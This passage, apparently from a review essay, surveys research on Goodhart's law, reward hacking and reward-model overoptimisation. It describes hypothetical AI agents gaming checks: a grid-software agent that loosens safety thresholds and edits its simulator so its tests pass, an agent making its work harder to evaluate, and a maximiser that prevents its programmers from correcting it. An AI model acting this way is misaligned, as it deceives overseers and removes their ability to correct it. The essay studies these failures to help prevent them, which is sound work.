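All these results concern the final state of the process. They don't establish how long the process takes or what happens along the way, because the model places almost no restrictions on how it reaches that state. True utility might fall from the first step, or it might rise for decades before falling. Actual Balance is therefore compatible with a proxy that is well worth maximising for a while, and a developer who stops early enough may never see the damage.

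In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) say more about when the damage begins by assuming more about the path the optimiser takes. In reinforcement learning, a policy's expected total reward is the sum, over every action in every situation, of how often the policy takes that action there multiplied by the reward for it. Later rewards usually count for less. Each policy can therefore be represented as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function defines the direction in this space in which total reward rises fastest.

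Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only move along it. It then takes whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. In the happiness example, true utility likewise rises until the system has used up its spare resources, then falls as the system moves along the resource limit.

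Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They drew the true rewards at random and made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random one. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as the pressure to maximise the proxy increased. A fall is therefore common but far from inevitable, at least for proxies like these, which distort the true reward rather than leave parts of it out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar rise and fall for language models.

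Karwowski and colleagues prove that a developer who knows the angle is at most θ can avoid the fall by stopping training before the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In their experiments, this rule prevented every fall. But it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within that angle might fall.

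Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. They define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources used to increase it. At (4, 2) in the happiness example, a little extra beauty takes about a quarter of the resources that the same amount of happiness would, so beauty is four times as sensitive and a proxy that tracks only happiness is out of date. They prove that the world converges to the best state if the proxy always includes the most and least sensitive features while the system keeps the others unchanged.

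Neth and another NeurIPS reviewer object that anyone who can compute these sensitivities already knows the true utility function and doesn't need a proxy. The reviewer also doubts that holding features still is desirable. For example, if the proxy leaves out the height of a growing tree, the system would have to keep cutting the tree back. Neth's less demanding suggestion is that people notice when things are getting worse, stop the system and look for a better proxy. Even this can be difficult, because harm may appear late or have some other cause, and the system must allow people to switch it off.

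### Proxies with errors in them

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model concerns proxies that leave something out. A proxy can also be inaccurate, and the effect of maximising it then depends heavily on how large its largest errors are. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring option is still the one expected to serve the goal best, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this can fail if the errors have a long tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. The highest scores then come mostly from enormous errors. Further selection may do nothing for the goal, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or may harm it, which they call the strong form.

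Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the proxy's error to depend on the goal. In one case, the worst options tend to have the largest errors, as when the weakest exam candidates are the most likely to cheat. Raising the pass mark then drives the average quality of those who pass towards its minimum. In their benign case, where goal and error are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks to zero while the goal keeps improving, so a vanishing correlation alone does not show that a proxy has begun to do harm.

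A proxy error that looks small can also matter a great deal. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that can collect a large reward M at a goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct everywhere except at a stepping stone on the way to the goal, where it gives M/20 per step. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward will stay on the stepping stone forever. For example, if M is 100 and each round takes about 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal yields about 0.1 per step and staying on the stepping stone yields 5. The error is a twentieth of M but fifty times the average reward per step from pursuing the goal.

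### Proxies that can never mislead

A developer who can't predict the route that training will take might look for a proxy that is safe on every route. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether such proxies exist. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

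J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under each function. If one function ranks two policies as equal and the other doesn't, that alone does not make the pair hackable.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but the proxy never ranks a set of rooms above one that is worth strictly more to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

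The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on half of all days and another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy scores the first 0.5 and the second 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of functions is unhackable only if the two are equivalent, ranking all policies identically, or one is trivial, rating every policy the same.

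This follows from the geometry of frequencies. If two reward functions point in even slightly different directions, some small change of policy increases one reward and decreases the other. Such a change is possible within the set of all stochastic policies. It is also possible within the set of policies that come within a small margin of the maximum reward, so considering only good policies doesn't help.

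Skalse and colleagues concluded that non-trivial safe proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones in the robot example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem, which fails if the policies' frequencies all lie on one line. For instance, if there are only two policies and one has a higher true reward, a proxy can only rank them the same way, rank them the opposite way or score them equally.

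The impossibility result is less alarming than it sounds because the definition behind it is very strict. One reversal anywhere makes a pair hackable, even if training would never find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, but a policy that did so while leaving the dishes dirty would be enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable. They call the definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

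The definition also ignores how much true reward is lost when a proxy reverses the order of two policies. A proxy whose value for every policy differs from the true total reward by at most some small amount ε will usually still be hackable. But the policy that maximises it can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, since the proxy can overstate the first policy's reward by at most ε and understate the second's by at most ε. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replies to arguments of this sort that realistic proxies can be wildly wrong in some situations, so no small ε bounds their error.

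Laidlaw and colleagues offer a looser definition. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some existing "base" policy, and hacking occurs if maximising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. For example, a traffic engineer might reward average speed because, in ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. This comparison with existing behaviour resembles Actual Balance and makes positive results possible. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much true reward improves when training penalises departures from the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives conditions under which maximising a corrected reward function can't do worse than the base policy.

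The strict theorem shows that developers can't certify an imperfect proxy just from how it ranks all possible policies. They also need to know which policies training is likely to reach, or how large the proxy's errors can be.

### Systems that only partly follow the score

A score may only partly drive a trained model's behaviour. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort, with diminishing returns, among N dimensions of quality, of which an evaluation scores only K. Each dimension i has a true weight wᵢ, and each scored dimension also has a weight rᵢ in the evaluation. The agent behaves as if the weight of a scored dimension were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and the weight of an unscored one were (1 − λ)wᵢ. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the true objective, drives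 the agent's behaviour.

Wang and Huang prove that such an agent never puts more effort into an unscored dimension than is optimal under the true objective, and that it puts in strictly less if every dimension receives some effort. For example, suppose two dimensions each have a weight of 1, but only one is scored. The quality of each is the square root of the effort it receives, and the agent has 10 units of effort to divide. The best division is 5 and 5, for a total quality of 4.47. If λ is 0.5, the agent acts on weights of 1 and 0.5, divides its effort 8 and 2, and achieves 4.24. As λ approaches 1, the agent abandons the unscored dimension and the total falls towards 3.16, which matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result.

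Wang and Huang credit the central idea to the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. They add a way to predict this distortion in AI systems, whose reward models developers can inspect. For each dimension, they calculate an index by dividing the weight the agent acts on by the true weight. If human raters reward pleasing answers more than accurate ones, for example, the index is higher for pleasing the user than for accuracy, and the model should become sycophantic.

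The proof may show less than the word "equilibrium" in the title suggests. Like Minimal Balance, it compares the agent with the best possible one, so it doesn't show that training on the score made anything worse. In the example above, the loss at λ = 0.5 is about 5 percent. The model treats the dimensions as separate, and Wang and Huang accept that the distortion shrinks if effort on a scored dimension also improves an unscored one.

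Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows when agents use tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and each pair that interacts adds a dimension to evaluate. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion must grow, but this doesn't follow, since the new dimensions may matter very little. They also reject using one overall score for everything the agent does, because a single number carries too little information. This reason seems inadequate, since a single number that weighted every dimension correctly would be the true objective, and maximising it would distort nothing. The harm comes from leaving dimensions out or weighting them wrongly, however many scores the evaluation produces.

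So far we have assumed that the agent doesn't try to change the evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some threshold of capability, an agent would start putting effort into degrading the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess. Over some range, a more capable agent might then serve its developers less well than a weaker one. They argue that a weak agent gains more from doing the work, but a strong agent has already made most of those gains and may gain more by making its work harder to assess. The conjecture assumes that evaluations don't cover more of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable. The argument for a single threshold also requires the net benefit of degrading the evaluation to rise steadily with capability, which they haven't proved in general.

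## Could an objective be detailed enough to be safe to maximise?

If a proxy does harm because it leaves something out, designers can add what is missing. OpenAI, for example, could have deducted points for circling in the lagoon, and then for any further exploit the boat learned. Whether such repairs could ever make an objective safe for a very capable system to maximise depends on how much the objective would have to contain.

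### Patching

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user didn't think to exclude these outcomes because no human rescuer would consider them. Each added condition rules out only one route to the goal, and there are far more routes than anyone can foresee. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

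Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* tells a similar story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so its programmers add a 100-point penalty for this. Suppose heroin had scored 90, cocaine 89 and jokes 10. Heroin now scores −10, but the AI's best option is cocaine, not jokes. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, a banned behaviour probably scored highly, and close variants of it are likely to score highly too. The programmers then ban other drugs, machines that administer drugs, payments to people who administer them and advertising campaigns for them. The AI behaves well until it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

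This argument applies to an AI that searches for whatever raises its score, in a world too complicated for anyone to list all the near variants of a bad plan. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where a ban on the centre square has no loophole because anyone can check all nine squares. Nor does it apply to a chess program's objective, which already defines winning exactly. One reply on Arbital's page is that the argument is right but may not matter much, because maximising some quantity minus a list of ad hoc penalties looks so unpromising that sensible developers wouldn't try it. That is a fair point about deliberate design, but developers who add a penalty to a reward whenever a model misbehaves are doing something similar, and they face the same problem if training has produced a maximiser.

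### How much information would a safe objective need?

A developer might hope to avoid endless patching by putting enough detail into the objective at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much detail that would take. It considers objectives that score outcomes, rather than ones that score the actions themselves, as when a model is trained to imitate people.

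One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Marklund and colleagues accept that a developer could patch either fault after identifying it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

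They define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorant agent. The first acts without any information about the world or what the designer wants, like a robot with an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward such an agent can achieve. It represents useless but harmless behaviour. For example, a grid whose coding agent does nothing continues to run as before.

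The other agent knows exactly how the world works but maximises a reward function chosen without any information about what the designer wants. For instance, the function might be a random neural network that scores camera images. A superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest, and the result would probably be terrible for people. The primordial value, V̄, is the best average true reward that maximising an uninformed function can achieve. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero and far below V₀, so harm in their model comes from pursuing the wrong objective competently.

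They call performance catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold V† between these two values. The threshold can lie anywhere from V₀ down to a baseline b. This baseline is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the best uninformed function. The definition is broad, because if the threshold is just below V₀, a result slightly worse than doing nothing counts as a catastrophe.

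Their main theorem says that an agent that maximises a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V†, b).

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. The attainability, p, is the probability that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the outcome for which this probability is highest. KL is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and b:

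V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)).

When b is very small, this is roughly V† × log₂(1/b). It reflects the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which increases as safe outcomes become rarer.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and so can't know which outcomes will be possible. The objective therefore has to rank many safe outcomes, so that the agent can take the highest-ranked one it can reach. If each outcome is attainable with probability one in a thousand, the ranking needs about a thousand entries.

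### From half a megabyte to a million terabytes

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.001 and the attainability is one in a million. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5005), or about 3.98 bits. Multiplying by a million gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the plain text of a novel. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so a designer who supplied the information this way would need to make at least 4 million choices. That is a lot of work but not prohibitive, though the bound is only a minimum and a safe objective might need much more.

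| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | one in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | one in a million | 1.2 megabytes |
| 0.5 | one in a billion | one in a million | 1.7 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | one in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |

Making safe outcomes a million times rarer only about triples the bound, because rarity enters through a logarithm. Attainability has a far larger effect.

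Marklund and colleagues suggest much bigger numbers. They say specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing one in full. If the designer and the agent share a numbered list of outcomes and one in a thousand is safe, the designer can usually identify a safe one with a number about ten bits long, however long its description is. For the divergence to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, which is the probability of tossing 16 trillion heads in a row.

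Safe outcomes may be that rare in one sense, because an outcome in this example is a complete record of the agent's future observations, and almost every possible record of that length is gibberish that no working grid would produce. But a short rule such as "the lights stay on" excludes nearly all of the gibberish, so the enormous figures are plausible only if no such rules are available.

### Do the assumptions hold?

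The theorem excludes such rules by assuming that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. Human preferences aren't independent in this way, since someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday. Yudkowsky notes that a finite message could describe every judgement a person would make, because a brain is finitely complicated. In a 2024 comment, he guesses that the message might be a few tens of thousands of bits long, and at any rate between a hundred and a billion.

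A million terabytes is 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, or eight billion times the top of that range. It is also about 80,000 bits per synapse in a brain with 100 trillion synapses. A designer's preferences can't contain more information than the designer's brain, apart from facts about the world that the agent could learn for itself, so the largest figures look impossible for any one person's preferences.

Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second theorem that allows some generalisation. It groups outcomes into cells, where outcomes in the same cell have the same reward and different cells have independent rewards. The bound has the same form, but p is now the probability that the agent can reach some outcome in a given cell. They argue that this needn't help, because a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome if the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in each cell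 are either all attainable or all unattainable.

The bound depends mostly on that condition. At the opposite extreme, suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63 percent of the time, and the bound in the worked example drops from 4 million bits to about 6. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes. A category such as "the grid works and nobody is hurt" is easy to reach, but it includes outcomes that people would hate for other reasons. Narrower categories are safer but harder to reach. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether any category is both broad enough for an agent to reach reliably and uniform enough for people to trust.

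The bound also assumes that the designer never revises the objective. If the agent could find out which outcomes were within reach and ask about those, the designer wouldn't need to prepare for the others. The factor 1/p would disappear, leaving about 4 bits in the worked example. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on systems that keep using feedback, questions and the environment to learn what people want. This looks like the most promising way around their theorem, but it requires people who can judge the outcomes the agent asks about, and an agent that keeps asking and accepts the answers. Arbital's happiness maximiser would have had no reason to do either once it could stop its programmers from editing it.

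Finally, the theorem applies to an agent that finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether today's systems, which usually run with fixed parameters after training, might still behave like such an agent.

### Values learned from data

Even if a safe objective needs a lot of information, people may not have to write it down. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as accurately as an average person. In his view, developers could soon ask a similar model about any outcome and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

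Barnett was criticising researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In a 2017 talk, Soares had described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like that, because GPT-4 generally did what he meant and not just what he literally said. He distinguishes the problem of specifying human values from the problem of getting an AI to care about them, and claims progress only on the first.

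Yudkowsky replies that he always expected a superintelligence to know what people would say about the mother in the burning building. His argument was about how much information has to get into the system's preferences, whereas a system needs only knowledge to predict people's answers. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly without sharing them.

Other participants in the same exchange object that language models trained to follow instructions not only understand them but usually carry them out as intended, though with odd lapses, such as writing a rhyming poem when a user has asked for one that doesn't rhyme. One participant adds that understanding has arrived before AI systems became capable enough to be lethal, so developers can now train systems towards it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues that models grasp concepts such as honesty and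 helpfulness very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Natural selection, by contrast, had no way to point human motivations directly at genetic fitness.

This is evidence that some of the information has reached the part of the system that determines its behaviour, and the objection that "knowing isn't caring" doesn't fully rebut it. But the evidence comes from systems that mostly carry out ordinary requests, so it doesn't establish that a learned value function would remain reliable if a powerful search were used to maximise it.

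Suppose a model approves every good plan and mistakenly approves one bad plan in a thousand. If people propose 1,000 plans, of which 900 are good, it approves all 900 and probably none of the bad ones. If a search instead generates a million strange plans, of which only 100 are good, it approves those 100 and about 1,000 bad ones. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgement. That seems right for assessing ordinary proposals, but a human judge with the same error rate would do as badly on the million strange plans.

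### A limited amount of optimisation

The danger therefore depends on how hard the system searches, and Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited search can do some good. Their agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best without information about the world or the designer's wishes. It then shifts towards policies with higher proxy reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence from its starting distribution. This multiplies each policy's initial probability by e^(λ × proxy reward), where λ measures optimisation pressure, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

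Under the theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, some proxy and some positive λ give a better average result than V₀, however few bits the designer can communicate. The theorem requires only that the initial policies might differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. On average, this proxy points slightly in the right direction, so a small enough shift towards it helps.

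The benefit can disappear quickly. Suppose an agent chooses among 500,000 good policies with a true value of 0.8 each, 500,000 mediocre ones with a true value of 0.2 each, and a single disastrous exploit with a true value of −1. The proxy scores each good policy 1, each mediocre one 0 and the exploit 10.

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Probability of the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
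| 0 | about one in a million | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 54% | −0.23 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.99 |

Moderate pressure improves the average because it favours the good policies, but doubling it makes disaster almost certain. The theorem doesn't show which λ a developer should choose, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny.

A proxy that is accurate enough for one system may also be too inaccurate for a more capable one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted-feature theorem assumes that a system can vary each feature freely within its budget. But an action usually affects several things people care about, and many of these rise and fall together in the situations that are easy to reach. For example, if an algorithm can only rank existing posts, the ones people value most may also be reasonably good for the community. An algorithm that can write its own posts may produce some that hold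 people's attention while making them miserable. The more states a system can reach, the larger the proxy's worst error among them can be, so the proxy has to be more accurate everywhere to keep that error within a safe limit.

This doesn't guarantee disaster, because more capable systems may also be better at learning what people want. Safety then depends on whether the learned objective becomes accurate enough to keep up with the greater accuracy that more capable systems need. GPT-4's grasp of ordinary moral judgements was an encouraging early result, but it doesn't show whether the learned objective will keep up.

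Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can determine in advance when optimisation will start to do harm. They rely on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that the effect of strong selection depends on how the largest errors in a proxy compare with the variation in the goal. Developers would have to compare the proxy with the goal to measure those errors, but they use a proxy because nobody can express the goal mathematically.

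A developer could instead ask people to judge a sample of outcomes, but this may miss the errors that matter. In the example above, a developer who checked 10,000 policies at random would have a 99 percent chance of missing the exploit. If they missed it, they would see only evidence that more optimisation was better.

Maier and colleagues go further and call severe failure a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any of the many directions that a proxy doesn't constrain. This is less convincing, because the mathematical results they cite cover only particular families of distributions, and a proxy can leave many directions unconstrained without the errors in them being large.

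They also argue that training almost never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because networks have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops before reaching the optimum. This adds another source of error, but it also means that real systems aren't the exact maximisers that Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting a model's capacity. But nobody can say how large the margin should be without locating the breaking point. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule avoids this problem only by assuming that the developer already knows how far the proxy's direction might differ from the true reward's.

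## What happens to real quality as training pushes a score higher?

To find when a proxy stops helping, researchers have to measure the true objective too. For a language model, that would mean paying people to compare answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead.

### A reward model as the gold standard

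The researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimised a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer with little compute, they could track both the proxy and gold scores throughout optimisation.

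The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model's parameters. With both methods, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Researchers call this final stage overoptimisation.

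Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and let R be the gain in gold score, measured in standard deviations. The curves fit two formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Loosely, α measures how much moving away from the original model helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off.

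For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of n gives a value of d. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero by d = 4. But ten answers per prompt are enough to get most of the peak gain, and it takes 24 million to lose all of it. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who could see only that score would think the policy at d = 4 was about twice as good as the one at d = 2.

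In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, rather than twice. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further for the same benefit, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

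Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the formulas by trying various shapes, so a good fit to the original data is only weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models have smaller values of β, and the decline is smooth enough to predict. In the example above, halving β to 0.125 would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double the gain at the peak. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

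A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable model will always exploit a given proxy sooner. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate a grader on purpose.

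Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. In their model, the largest possible gain is roughly

σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p measures how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. While K is below log(pM), further optimisation can help. Beyond that point, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support any more improvement. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

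The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). With the smallest proxies, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

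Their formula describes the best possible use of the comparisons, so it levels off and never falls, and it doesn't explain why gold scores fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to proxies giving inaccurate scores to answers unlike those in their training data. If so, collecting new comparisons on the optimised model's answers and training a new proxy should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, their own formula implies that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score.

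### How good is the gold standard?

In these experiments, the true objective is the output of a reward model, the gold model. It shares an architecture with the proxies, so they may make the same errors, and an answer that exploits a shared error would look like a real improvement. The experiments also leave out any gap between what people mark as better and what they want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same judgements would have scored this behaviour highly.

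The same rise and fall appears with a different judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used the language model GPT-4 to judge how often the trained models' answers beat human-written ones. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so longer answers alone don't explain it. GPT-4 is still a proxy for human judgement, but the pattern doesn't depend on using one reward model to grade another.

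### Stopping without a gold model

A developer without a gold model can't measure when real quality peaks. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule instead uses θ, an upper bound on the angle between the directions of the proxy and true rewards.

Suppose θ is 30 degrees, so the rule stops training once the proxy rises at less than half (sin θ) of the steepest rate. When training meets the first face of the set of possible policies, it has to turn, say to 40 degrees from the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises at 0.77 times the steepest rate. A true reward that points 30 degrees further away is 70 degrees from the direction of travel, so it still rises. If the next face turns the path to 70 degrees from the proxy's direction, the proxy would rise at only 0.34 times the steepest rate, so the rule stops training there. Continuing would lower that true reward, which is now 100 degrees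 from the direction of travel.

The proxy's gain per unit of movement can only shrink along such a path, so the danger comes late in training. But most true rewards within 30 degrees of the proxy would keep rising after the second turn, so stopping there would usually give up further improvement.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule also requires estimates of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. For large systems, these estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation.

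### Can a KL penalty do the job?

Developers of language models more often add a KL penalty to the reward. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty worked only as early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy stop sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if errors make the proxy scores of the original model's answers heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

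Suppose the probability that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produced them once in a hundred answers would raise the average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that produced errors above a million once in 100,000 answers would also raise the average by at least 10, but at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. Nearly all of its answers would be the same as before, so their true quality would hardly change.

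This trick depends on the errors having a heavy tail. If the probability of an error above t were e^−t, each of these policies would have a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of error real reward models have by using two open ones to score random text and answers from a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails, although one reward model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that one of the reward models would overrate. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Getting the chat model to produce it once in a hundred answers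 would take about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by roughly 0.02.

That result is reassuring but hard to reconcile with the gold-model experiments, in which quality fell. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might have found heavy tails in the open ones too.

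Light-tailed errors in a proxy score don't guarantee that pushing the score higher improves quality unless the errors are also independent of quality. Suppose the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its scores for ordinary answers are noisy. The very highest scores will then go mostly to ordinary answers that the noise happened to favour, and selecting harder won't push quality above the ordinary range. So the open models' light tails rule out one way for a KL penalty to fail, but don't show that the penalty keeps training safe.

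A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but the capped reward may not match the intended objective. For example, if a trading agent's penalty for losses were capped, it would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

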